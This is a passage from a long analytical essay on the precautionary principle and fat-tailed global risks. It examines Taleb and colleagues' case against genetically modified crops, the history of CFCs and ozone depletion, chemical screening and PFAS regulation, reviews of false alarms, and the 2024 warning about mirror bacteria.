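Only risks in the bottom right quadrant warrant a ban regardless of the benefits. In the other three, people may weigh costs against benefits as usual. Taleb and colleagues answer the objection that even crossing the road is risky by arguing that one pedestrian's death does not cause others, so road deaths across a population have a thin tail. They respond similarly to the joke about the Loch Ness monster, whose existence nobody has disproved, because a real monster would be dangerous only in Loch Ness. Vaccines are also exempt, as are antibiotics used on a limited scale.

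These replies rebut the crudest form of the paralysis charge. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who is otherwise sceptical of arguments about the burden of proof, accepts the distinction they rely on. Gelman (2015) contrasts car crashes, which kill people more or less independently, with asteroid impacts and world wars, which can kill enormous numbers at once.

The two questions are more closely related than the table suggests. Taleb and colleagues derive fat tails from interdependence. Many small independent harms add up to a predictable total, but when the parts of a system affect one another, a failure can cascade, as it did through the banks in 2008. If connection alone made a tail fat, the top right quadrant would be empty, and the ban would cover every technology used worldwide. Air travel would be an obvious candidate because it spreads epidemics. Three of the five authors called for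 travel restrictions in January 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, but they were responding to a particular virus rather than objecting to air travel itself.

### Why reactors are exempt and seeds are not

Taleb and colleagues accept that a reactor accident or leaking waste could do great damage, and that some waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. But engineers have studied these dangers extensively, and the harm from a small number of reactors would not be global. Taleb and colleagues also argue that many small doses of radiation do less damage than one large dose of the same total. A government can therefore limit the danger by limiting the amount of nuclear power. They would no longer exempt nuclear power if the industry grew so large that the threat was no longer local. Taleb discloses that an American nuclear industry association paid him to lecture on risk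 in 2011.

Limiting the quantity may not work for crops, because seeds reproduce. A modified plant can also cross with a wild relative, after which nobody can separate the two populations. According to the paper, almost everyone is also exposed through food. In 2014, almost 90% of the maize and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified, and maize goes into syrup, oil and starch as well as cereals. Farmers also plant single crops over large areas, so a hidden defect could affect much of the food supply at once.

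Tagliabue calls the comparison bewildering and objects that it treats nuclear holocaust as a local matter. That is unfair, since the comparison is about power stations, not weapons. Its distinction between a substance that can only leak and an organism that can multiply is reasonable, and amounts to the propagation test.

The evidence of a fat tail, however, is stronger for nuclear power than for modified crops. In a 2016 statistical study of nuclear accidents, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette found that the costs had a very fat tail. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost several times as much as all the other accidents in their database. Nobody has a comparable list of accidents with modified crops. Nuclear power thus passes the tail-evidence test but not the propagation test. Modified crops can spread, but evidence of a fat tail is lacking, so Taleb and colleagues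 have to infer one from the way plant breeders make the crops.

### Infinite costs and practically zero risks

The ban applies regardless of benefits because Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever has no finite total. Any chance of ruin then outweighs any finite benefit. They add that uncertainty about the probability of ruin is enough to produce the same result, even if the best estimate is zero.

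The NESS (2014), a sceptics' website, asks whether this would make any permanent harm infinite, however small. The loss of one beetle species is permanent, but few people would give up every finite benefit to avoid a tiny chance of it. Taleb and colleagues say they are concerned only with the complete destruction of a system or of some irreplaceable part of it, so they have to decide which parts are irreplaceable. Life on Earth will eventually end as the Sun grows hotter, so even its early extinction would mean losing a finite amount of time. That loss would be enormous, but because it is finite, its probability still matters.

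The authors need to exempt harmless actions, or they would have to forbid scratching one's nose in case it set off a chain of events that ended life on Earth. They argue that some risks are "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations every day for three billion years.

This is a sensible reply, but it is inconsistent with the argument from infinite harm. A trillion variations a day for three billion years comes to about 10^24. If none of them ended life, the usual statistical upper limit on the risk from each is about 3 in 10^24, which is still above zero. If ruin were infinitely harmful, scratching one's nose would still have infinite expected harm. Survivors would also see an unbroken record however dangerous the variations were, a gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the argument about colliders.

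Calling the risk from nose-scratching practically zero means accepting some threshold below which a chance of ruin doesn't matter. A plant breeder can then ask whether the risk from a particular crop is also below that threshold, which is a question about biology.

Taleb and colleagues make a stronger argument when they warn against relying on a short safety record. They compare it to playing Russian roulette once and concluding that the gun is harmless. If each of the 225 Philippine approvals counts as one exposure, the absence of a global disaster only shows, with 95% confidence, that the risk per approval is below about 1.3%. Anyone who thinks the true risk is far smaller needs reasons beyond that record.

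### Two arguments from natural selection

Taleb and colleagues contrast evolution and traditional breeding, which they call bottom-up, with genetic engineering, which they call top-down. A new mutation starts in one plant and spreads slowly, so a harmful one usually dies out while it is still local. Farmers selecting seed over generations work in a similar way. Engineers add a gene from a distant species and distribute the result over millions of hectares within a few years. Taleb and colleagues compare this to a virus that jumps from animals to people, which can be especially deadly because it did not evolve alongside its new hosts.

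Weitzman, despite his dismal theorem, used natural selection to reach the opposite conclusion. He thought that wild plants had already undergone countless small mutations, perhaps comparable to the larger changes engineers make. If a trait were a great advantage in the wild, wild plants would probably have evolved it already, so a crop altered to suit people is unlikely to outcompete them. He regarded herbicide-resistant "superweeds" as a minor problem, and noted that engineers could add genes to stop modified plants from reproducing. (No company has sold seeds with such genes.) Wagner and Weitzman (2015), in *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, judge the chance of havoc in the wild to be slim. They add that leading biotechnologists worry less than the public about modified crops, whereas leading climate scientists worry more than the public about warming.

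Taleb and colleagues infer that a new organism is dangerous because nobody has tested it for long, while Weitzman infers that it is safe because similar organisms have failed to take over. Weitzman's argument at least gives a reason to expect that one particular disaster won't happen. But it doesn't cover human health, since evolution does not remove plants for being poisonous to people.

It also has exceptions. In 2003, Allison Snow and colleagues reported on wild sunflowers that carried an insect-resistance gene from a modified crop. These sunflowers suffered less insect damage, and at one site they produced about 55% more seed than sunflowers without the gene. The gene came from a bacterium, so it was unlikely to have arisen through the sunflower's own mutations. Still, an increase in seed production is very far from enough for a plant to take over the planet.

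The potato is a worse exception to the claim that bottom-up breeding gives thin tails. Critics of the paper noted that Europeans brought potatoes from the Americas without causing an environmental disaster. Taleb and colleagues reply that people in the Americas had developed potatoes by gradual tinkering, and that any harmful effects would have stopped them from spreading. But potatoes did spread, and in the 1840s a blight destroyed potato crops across Europe. About a million people died in Ireland, where much of the population depended on a single traditional variety. The danger came from growing one variety almost everywhere, and slow selection by farmers did not prevent it.

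### The biologists' objections and the authors' replies

In his review of the paper, the biologist Trevor Charles asked for an example of a mechanism by which a modified crop could cause global harm. *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014) points to financial panics, power cuts and epidemics, which it says have different mechanisms but all spread harm through connected parts. It also suggests several ways in which modified food might damage health, including pesticide residues and the effects of inserted genes on how cells regulate themselves. One reader of Gelman's post objected that none of these has much to do with ruin. Harm to some consumers' health would be a reason to test food carefully, but it would not threaten humanity's survival.

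The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, tried to work out what the disaster would be. In its reconstruction, a modified gene moves into other crops and makes one variety so attractive that farmers plant it all over the world. A new disease then destroys that variety, and humanity starves. The group objects that no known process moves genes on the scale required, that no crop variety grows well in every climate, and that few if any plant diseases thrive in every climate. It adds that a conventionally bred crop could in principle cause the same disaster.

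This reply addresses the critics' own scenario, and Taleb and colleagues could say that they had a different one in mind. But the critics had to invent one because the paper does not give any. New diseases still devastate crops, so the Parrott Lab is too confident when it says that epidemics causing widespread crop failure disappeared decades ago. In 1970, a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop because most hybrids shared a genetic weakness that conventional breeders had introduced. That episode supports Taleb and colleagues' fear of uniformity, but not their claim that genetic engineering is what makes uniformity dangerous.

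Tagliabue argues that "genetically modified organism" is not a coherent category. Breeders also create new varieties by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which causes random mutations. One herbicide-tolerant maize was made this way and others by genetic engineering, but the fat-tail argument against genetically modified crops applies only to the engineered ones. He adds that breeders cross each engineered trait into tens or hundreds of local varieties, so an engineered crop is not necessarily uniform.

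Charles had raised the same problem, and the authors answered by citing a 2004 report from the US National Academies, which ranked twelve breeding methods by how likely they are to have unintended effects. Three of the four riskiest were forms of genetic engineering, but the riskiest of all was mutation breeding with radiation or chemicals. The safest form of engineering, which uses a soil bacterium to transfer a gene from a closely related species, ranked as less risky than an ordinary cross between closely related species. The authors reply that the ranking covers genetic effects and might look different for ecological ones. They also think heavy mutation would usually leave a plant too weak to be dangerous. Both points are reasonable, but they are claims about biology, and the ranking does not show the sharp division between engineering and breeding that the paper relies on.

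The paper's broader reply is that biologists are the wrong experts, just as a gambler who wants to understand roulette should consult a probability theorist rather than the carpenter who built the wheel. One of Gelman's readers answered that knowing how the wheel was built helps you judge whether it is fair. Similarly, establishing whether a particular crop's risks are fat-tailed requires knowledge of plants, since probability theory can only show what follows if they are.

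*Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, a later reply to critics, says that a rational opponent could try to show that the tail is thin or that the effects are not systemic. That is fair in principle, but the reply also tells Charles that "we do not need evidence of harm" and assumes a fat tail until somebody disproves it. The tail-evidence test instead puts the burden of proof on those who claim the tail is fat.

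### What has happened in the fields

In 2016, the US National Academies published a review of about 900 studies of modified crops. Its committee found no substantiated evidence that the modified foods on the market were riskier to health than conventional ones. It compared long-term trends in cancer and other diseases in North America with those in western Europe, where people eat much less modified food, and found no pattern suggesting that the crops caused disease. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, although it called resistance in weeds and insects a major agricultural problem. The committee recommended that regulators judge a new variety by its traits rather than the method that produced it.

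Taleb and colleagues could accept all of this and still say, correctly, that no health survey can exclude a rare catastrophe. Their case depends on spread, so evidence about spread is more useful.

Modified genes have escaped into the wild. An engineered grass that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate spread from test plots in Oregon and Idaho in the early 2000s and established itself along irrigation canals. The 2016 committee agreed that genes had moved from crops to wild relatives, but found no case in which this had harmed the environment. Tolerance to a weedkiller helps a wild plant only where people spray that weedkiller.

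Resistant weeds have caused more trouble. Glyphosate now fails to kill some populations of more than 50 weed species, largely because farmers sprayed so much of it on tolerant crops. Most of these weeds evolved resistance themselves rather than acquiring it from the crops. The first known case, an Australian ryegrass in 1996, did not involve modified crops. Resistance has spread across continents without anyone intending it, as one would expect from the fat-tail argument. It makes farming more expensive, but farmers can use other weedkillers, plough more or change crops.

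Modified crops have had mixed effects on pesticide use. A 2014 analysis by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, which both Charles and one of Gelman's readers cite, found that adopting these crops cut chemical pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22% on average. Taleb and colleagues respond that crops which make their own insecticide may leave more of it in the food, and that resistant weeds are pushing pesticide use up again. Like most of the evidence on modified crops, these findings help in weighing costs and benefits, which they think is the wrong method here.

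### Golden Rice and Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. One of his examples was Golden Rice, a rice engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Planting it might have unknown harmful effects, but not planting it might leave children short of vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that this deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, about half of whom die within a year of losing their sight. Sunstein thinks the principle seems clear only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to fear new dangers more than familiar ones and to assume that nature is benign.

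Taleb and colleagues say they trust nature because of its long record of avoiding ruin, not because they think it is benign. They say Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. They argue that malnutrition is terrible but local, so it cannot justify even a small risk to everyone. They compare using modified crops to fight hunger to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. They add that vitamin A can be supplied in other ways, such as adding it to food, and that the maize Americans turn into ethanol could feed about two-thirds of a billion people.

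The existence of alternatives is a good argument, but it is an ordinary cost-benefit argument. Their main reply works only if refusing modified crops carries no systemic risk, which is doubtful. The Cavendish banana, which dominates world exports, is a conventionally bred plant that growers propagate as clones. A soil fungus that kills it is spreading between continents, and in 2024 Australian regulators approved a banana engineered to resist the fungus. Losing the Cavendish would not ruin humanity, but a similar disease in wheat or rice could cause a global famine, and genetic engineering might be the quickest remedy. In that case, both planting modified crops and refusing them could fall in the bottom right quadrant.

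Courts in the Philippines have had to make this choice. PhilRice, the government's rice institute, received a permit to grow Golden Rice commercially in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked it in April 2024. The Philippine News Agency reported in *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* that the court ordered a halt to commercial growing, field tests, and work on an insect-resistant eggplant. The petitioners included Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists. The Manila Bulletin reported that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about environmental effects, and that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the decision in December 2025.

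No new crop could meet that standard if courts applied it literally, and the Philippines has not applied it to every crop. Its farmers grow modified maize on about 741,000 hectares. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), from the pro-biotechnology group ISAAA, notes that regulators approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. Masipag has asked the government to suspend that rice too. Its objections, reported in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), include weak monitoring, the loss of traditional seeds and the risk that small farmers will fall into debt. None of these objections depends on a fat tail, and a government can weigh all of them against the benefit to children and mothers who lack iron and zinc.

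In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes. When regulators can identify a catastrophic outcome but not how likely it is, they should compare the worst case under each option and give special weight to avoiding the worst of them. They should also consider the cost of the precautions and any new dangers they create. Unlike Taleb and colleagues, Sunstein applies the same scrutiny to refusing a technology as to using it.

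The worst case of refusing Golden Rice is fairly clear, because doctors know what vitamin A deficiency does. The worst case of planting it is a catastrophe nobody has described, in a plant that mostly fertilises itself and whose leaves already contain beta-carotene. If regulators may count an undescribed catastrophe against planting, they can imagine one for refusing as well, and comparing the worst cases no longer helps them decide. Sunstein's principle works only if regulators first exclude implausible worst cases, and he gives no precise threshold for doing so.

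## New chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced poisonous refrigerants and seemed harmless for over forty years. Then chemists worked out that they destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are a hard case for anyone who wants a causal mechanism before taking a danger seriously, because regulators who followed that rule would have approved them in 1930. But companies have introduced hundreds of thousands of other chemicals, and very few of them are known to have caused global harm.

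### A safe refrigerant

Early household refrigerators used gases such as sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. McLinden and Huber (2020), in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, describe how Thomas Midgley and two colleagues at General Motors looked for a stable, non-toxic and non-flammable replacement. The team went through the periodic table and eliminated the metals, the noble gases and the elements that mostly form toxic or unstable compounds, which left eight elements, including fluorine, chlorine and bromine. They settled on compounds of carbon with fluorine and chlorine, and commercial production began in 1931.

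Manufacturers later used CFCs to make foam, clean equipment and propel sprays. The number of aerosol cans rose from 4.5 million in 1947 to 2.3 billion in 1968, as Hadly recounts in *Making America great again requires acting on scientific knowledge* (2018). In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that the atmosphere still held nearly all of the two main CFCs ever produced. They wanted to use the gases to track how air moves, and wrote that the presence of these gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

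Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gases would eventually go. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, describes how he and Mario Molina checked the processes that normally remove gases from the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks some gases apart, rain dissolves others, and many react with oxidising molecules in the air. None of this happens to CFCs at any significant rate, so they drift upwards for decades. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to split off their chlorine atoms, which then react with ozone (O₃):

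Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up an oxygen atom that could have formed another ozone molecule, and frees the chlorine atom to react again. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland published the mechanism in 1974, and the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978.

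Scientists then became less worried. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that continued production at 1977 levels would eventually reduce global ozone by 5% to 7%. By 1984 it thought total ozone might even increase by 1%, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by 40% to 50% every spring.

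Molina and Rowland were right about chlorine, but their mechanism was incomplete. The second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the weak polar sunlight, and most of the chlorine should have been bound in inactive compounds. Researchers found that reactions on icy clouds during the polar night release this chlorine. When the sun returns, ClO molecules react with one another, which frees chlorine without oxygen atoms. Doubling the amount of ClO quadruples the rate of this reaction, so ozone losses can increase suddenly. As with the lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo bomb, the forecasters had left out the reaction that mattered most.

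### The luck of choosing chlorine

In *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), Paul Crutzen, who shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, asked what would have happened if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds. He pointed out that bromine is far more destructive to ozone than chlorine. By current estimates it is roughly 60 times as destructive per atom, and it does not need icy clouds to become active. Crutzen thought there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

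Midgley's list included bromine, but his team had noticed that toxicity tends to fall towards the top of the periodic table. Bromine is below chlorine, so they moved away from it for reasons unrelated to ozone. Crutzen's scenario also assumes that companies would have sold bromine compounds in similar quantities to CFCs. They sold some as fire-extinguishing agents, but in far smaller quantities than CFCs.

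Even with chlorine, the damage could have been much greater. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* reviews simulations of a world without the 1987 treaty that first limited CFCs and later phased them out. In one, by Paul Newman and colleagues, ozone-depleting gases increased by 3% a year and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) report *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives 2066 as the expected date for Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992.

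In 1930 CFCs would have failed all three tests. Nobody had identified a mechanism for harm, there were no earlier accidents from which to estimate a tail, and the gases cannot reproduce. A chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules but does not make more chlorine, so the damage is limited by how much people release. The harm was still global, because people released the gases all over the world. But because of that limit, a treaty could stop the problem from growing, which would not be true of a virus.

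The mechanism test worked better once Molina and Rowland had published, because their paper gave governments a specific reason to act 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Demanding a mechanism was therefore a poor way to decide whether CFCs were safe to introduce, but a good way to decide when to start restricting them. Crutzen's example suggests that its success in guiding restrictions also depended on luck, because a more destructive chemical might have done its damage before anyone could explain how.

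### Hundreds of thousands of other chemicals

A critic can reply that CFCs are famous because they are exceptional. In 2020 Zhanyun Wang and colleagues counted more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures that companies had registered for production and use. The Montreal Protocol now controls about 100 ozone-depleting substances. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lived toxic pollutants such as the insecticide DDT, has fewer than 40 entries, although some cover large families of chemicals. If 350 chemicals in all have caused global harm, someone who raised the alarm about every new chemical would have been wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

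This is a numerical version of the objection that the argument proves too much. Blocking all those chemicals would also have done harm, as Sunstein says of precaution in general. In 1930, for instance, it would have left families with sulfur dioxide, a toxic refrigerant, in their kitchens.

The count includes only harms that people have discovered, though, and discovery can take a long time. CFCs were on sale for more than forty years before anyone identified the danger. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (Scheringer, Arp and Cousins, 2026) reports that PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, had been on the market for 75 years when it was officially identified as a human carcinogen in 2024. Many chemicals are newer than that, and companies make others in quantities too small to affect the whole planet. The lack of known harm from these chemicals is weak evidence that they would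 be safe if people used them as widely as CFCs.

But even if ten times the assumed 350 chemicals are dangerous, 99% of chemicals still pose no global threat. Regulators therefore need a warning sign that few chemicals have and that they can check for before the harm appears.

### Screening without a known mechanism

Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, tried to find one. A planetary boundary is a proposed limit on how far people can safely disturb one of the Earth's systems. They argue that chemical pollution has many such boundaries, not just one, and that a chemical poses an unknown threat of this kind if it meets three conditions:

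1. It has a disruptive effect that nobody knew about.
2. Nobody discovers the effect until it is global.
3. The effect cannot readily be reversed.

Nobody can confirm the first two conditions in advance, because both refer to an effect that is still unknown. But chemists can measure how long a substance lasts and how far it travels. A chemical that breaks down within days is unlikely to build up around the world, and its concentration falls quickly once people stop releasing it. The table assumes constant yearly releases and a constant rate of breakdown.

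| Average lifetime | Amount that eventually builds up | Left 10 years after releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 week's releases | almost none |
| 1 year | 1 year's releases | 0.005% |
| 10 years | 10 years' releases | 37% |
| 100 years | 100 years' releases | 90% |

One of the two main CFCs has a lifetime of about 100 years. If a government waits for clear evidence that such a chemical is harmful, most of the pollution accumulated by then will remain for decades. Persistence makes a mistake much harder to correct, though it does not show that a chemical is harmful.

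MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, developed the three conditions into profiles that regulators could use to rank chemicals. They found it hardest to predict which chemicals might have an unknown effect on a vital Earth system. They recommended ranking chemicals mainly by how the environment is exposed to them, while scientists monitor the vital systems for unexpected changes.

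Some people worried about CFCs on these grounds before anybody knew the mechanism. In 1972 the manufacturer DuPont invited other producers to a meeting about the ecology of fluorocarbons. DuPont noted that almost a billion pounds a year were escaping and might be accumulating in the atmosphere, and said it would be prudent to investigate the effects. That year the biochemist Peter Goldman also warned that the stability of the carbon–fluorine bond made such compounds at least a potential environmental threat. These warnings came only two years before Molina and Rowland's paper, but anyone who regarded stability as a warning sign could have raised the question in 1930, because Midgley had wanted a stable gas from the beginning.

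Which chemicals a screen flags depends on what it tests for besides persistence. Regulators often look for chemicals that are persistent, build up in living things and are toxic. DDT meets all three criteria, but CFCs would have passed the screen because they have low toxicity and do not build up in animals. Screening for mobility in water instead would miss DDT, which clings to soil and fat. Gases that spread through the air need a different measure of mobility.

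In 2023 the European Union (EU) created a hazard class for substances that are "very persistent and very mobile", with no requirement to show that they are toxic. A substance qualifies if, for example, it has a half-life in fresh water of more than 60 days and binds only weakly to soil. The class has applied to substances new to the market since May 2025 and to existing ones since November 2026. It lets regulators screen substances without identifying how they would cause harm, although classification requires labelling and does not ban anything by itself.

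Persistence alone would be too broad a reason for alarm. Argon lasts indefinitely and spreads everywhere, but it has always made up almost 1% of the air, so life has already been exposed to it worldwide without global harm. For synthetic chemicals with no such record, the screen still produces many false positives. Suppose 1 chemical in 1,000 is a global threat, and a screen flags 3% of all chemicals and catches 90% of the threats. About 1 in 33 of the flagged chemicals would be a threat. That is thirty times the original rate and a good reason for further tests, but a weak reason to ban a chemical that has no substitute.

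Scheringer and colleagues go further and say people should strictly avoid persistent chemicals wherever possible, even if they are not especially toxic. The qualification "wherever possible" matters because persistence is often what makes a chemical useful. Persistence can also be harder to avoid than it looks. Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with related gases that did less damage to ozone, then with others that did none but warmed the climate strongly. The newest replacements break down quickly, but some of them turn into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which is extremely persistent and accumulates in water. A screen therefore has to cover a chemical's breakdown products as well as the chemical itself.

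### PFAS

TFA is one of thousands of PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), whose strong carbon–fluorine bonds resist heat, water and grease. Companies have used PFAS since the 1940s in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Scheringer and colleagues think both CFCs and PFAS meet the three conditions set by Persson and colleagues.

| Condition | CFCs | PFAS |
|---|---|---|
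| Unknown disruptive effect | Ozone loss, explained in 1974 | Cancer in the case of PFOA; possible harm to reproduction in the case of TFA |
| Global before discovery | In air worldwide by the early 1970s | In human blood and wildlife worldwide by the early 2000s |
| Not readily reversible | Antarctic recovery expected around 2066 | Many do not break down in nature |

PFAS fit the argument less well than ozone-depleting chemicals do. Losing two-thirds of the ozone layer would be a disaster for everyone, because it protects nearly all life on land. A carcinogen in drinking water can cause serious harm around the world without threatening civilisation. Some of the exposure is also reversible. American manufacturers phased out PFOS, another of the best-known PFAS, and its average level in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% between 1999 and 2018. A chemical can therefore meet the three conditions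 without posing a risk of ruin.

Governments disagree about whether to regulate PFAS one at a time or as a family. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency set limits for six of them in drinking water. In May 2025 the agency said it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, delay the deadline for meeting them from 2029 to 2031, and withdraw the others. That month the members of the Stockholm Convention added another group, the long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, to the three kinds of PFAS already on the convention's list.

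In 2023, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting the whole PFAS family in the EU, with exemptions for some uses. They published a revised proposal in August 2025, and the EU's chemicals agency planned to finish its scientific evaluation in 2026. EU limits on PFAS in drinking water have applied since January 2026.

The five countries rely mainly on persistence, because nobody has tested most members of the family for toxicity. This avoids a problem that Scheringer and colleagues identify in the history of PFAS: regulators had no accepted way to extend findings from a few well-studied chemicals to the rest. They also report that industries already depended on the chemicals by the time serious risks became visible. But regulating by family treats very different substances alike. Manufacturers argue, for example, that the solid plastics in the family are too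 large and inert to enter living cells.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Anyone who recommends acting on such warning signs needs to know how often doing so would be a mistake. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators or campaigners of overreacting. They found the cases through literature searches and interviews, and most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% to 95%, that the suspected risk did not exist.

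| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Health effects of Teflon |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only some of the harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution created or risked another harm | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were about swine flu in 1976, the safety of eating irradiated food, and the return of the maize fungus that had struck American farms in 1970. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The result is awkward for the critics, who presumably chose cases they thought would support them. Some critics had included the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer in their lists of supposed false alarms.

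The review is a much less reliable guide to how often precaution goes wrong. Of the 32 cases it treats as settled, 4 were false alarms. If all 32 unsettled cases also turned out to be harmless, 36 of the 64 would be false alarms. The review also leaves out 11 alarms without regulation, including the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. A study of regulation can reasonably omit that claim, but a count of false alarms should include it.

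*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for calling many highly uncertain risks real. Cox argued that it sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. The 2013 list still counts monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that food regulators generally consider safe, as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner admit that the categories are somewhat subjective, but think other researchers would also find few false alarms.

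False alarms can also be hard to detect, because if a regulator refuses a harmless chemical, nobody uses it for decades and finds out that it was safe. Hansen and Tickner argue that people can quickly catch over-regulation, but their own examples suggest otherwise. American law required a cancer warning on saccharin from 1977 until 2000 because of tumours in rats, which developed through a process that does not seem to occur in people.

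Most of the 88 alarms also began with a specific suspicion, such as an animal experiment or a cluster of illnesses, so a low rate of false alarms among them would not show that alarms based only on the possibility of unknown extreme harms are equally reliable.

A specific suspicion can be wrong even when the danger passes all three tests. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Doctors knew how flu kills and spreads, and the virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, about a hundred times as many as die of flu in a typical year. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme because of a rare nerve disease, which struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them, a rate that implies 200 to 400 cases.

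The virus never returned. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time. One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have avoided nearly all the illness caused by the vaccine, but other officials feared they could not distribute it fast enough if the virus came back.

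## Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria do not exist, whereas CFCs and the 1976 flu virus already did when officials had to decide what to do about them. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Evolution proceeds in small steps and could not reverse every molecule at once, so such an organism could come only from a laboratory.

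Some biologists used to think mirror life would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested it would not affect other organisms and could support a separate industrial biology immune to infection. In December 2024, Church and 37 other scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned that the mismatch with ordinary life that had made it seem safe could make it extremely dangerous.

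### The 2024 warning

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to notice a mirror bacterium or to break it down. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally comes before an immune response and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply in humans, other animals and plants.

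Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They concluded that nobody should create them unless compelling evidence emerges that doing so would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

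This puts the burden of proof on the technology's supporters, as Taleb and colleagues did with genetically modified crops. But Adamala and colleagues describe how the disaster would happen, and other scientists can check some of the steps with existing mirror molecules. For example, researchers could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, whereas ordinary DNA lasted only a day.

Adamala and colleagues don't think containment would be enough, since laboratory accidents happen fairly regularly and evolution or misuse could defeat built-in safeguards. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, cite a study of about 70 cases between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidents, in which human actions exposed people to dangerous pathogens. Health services can usually manage the rare escape of an ordinary pathogen, but a mirror bacterium that established itself in the wild might remain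 there permanently.

### How copying makes a tail fat

A branching process is a simple model of anything that spreads by making copies of itself. Each copy makes R further copies on average and then disappears. A single start leads to an average of R copies in the next generation, then R², and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The table assumes that the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent chance events.

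| R | Average total | Chance of more than 100 | More than 1,000 | More than 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.001% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 1 | infinite | 8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

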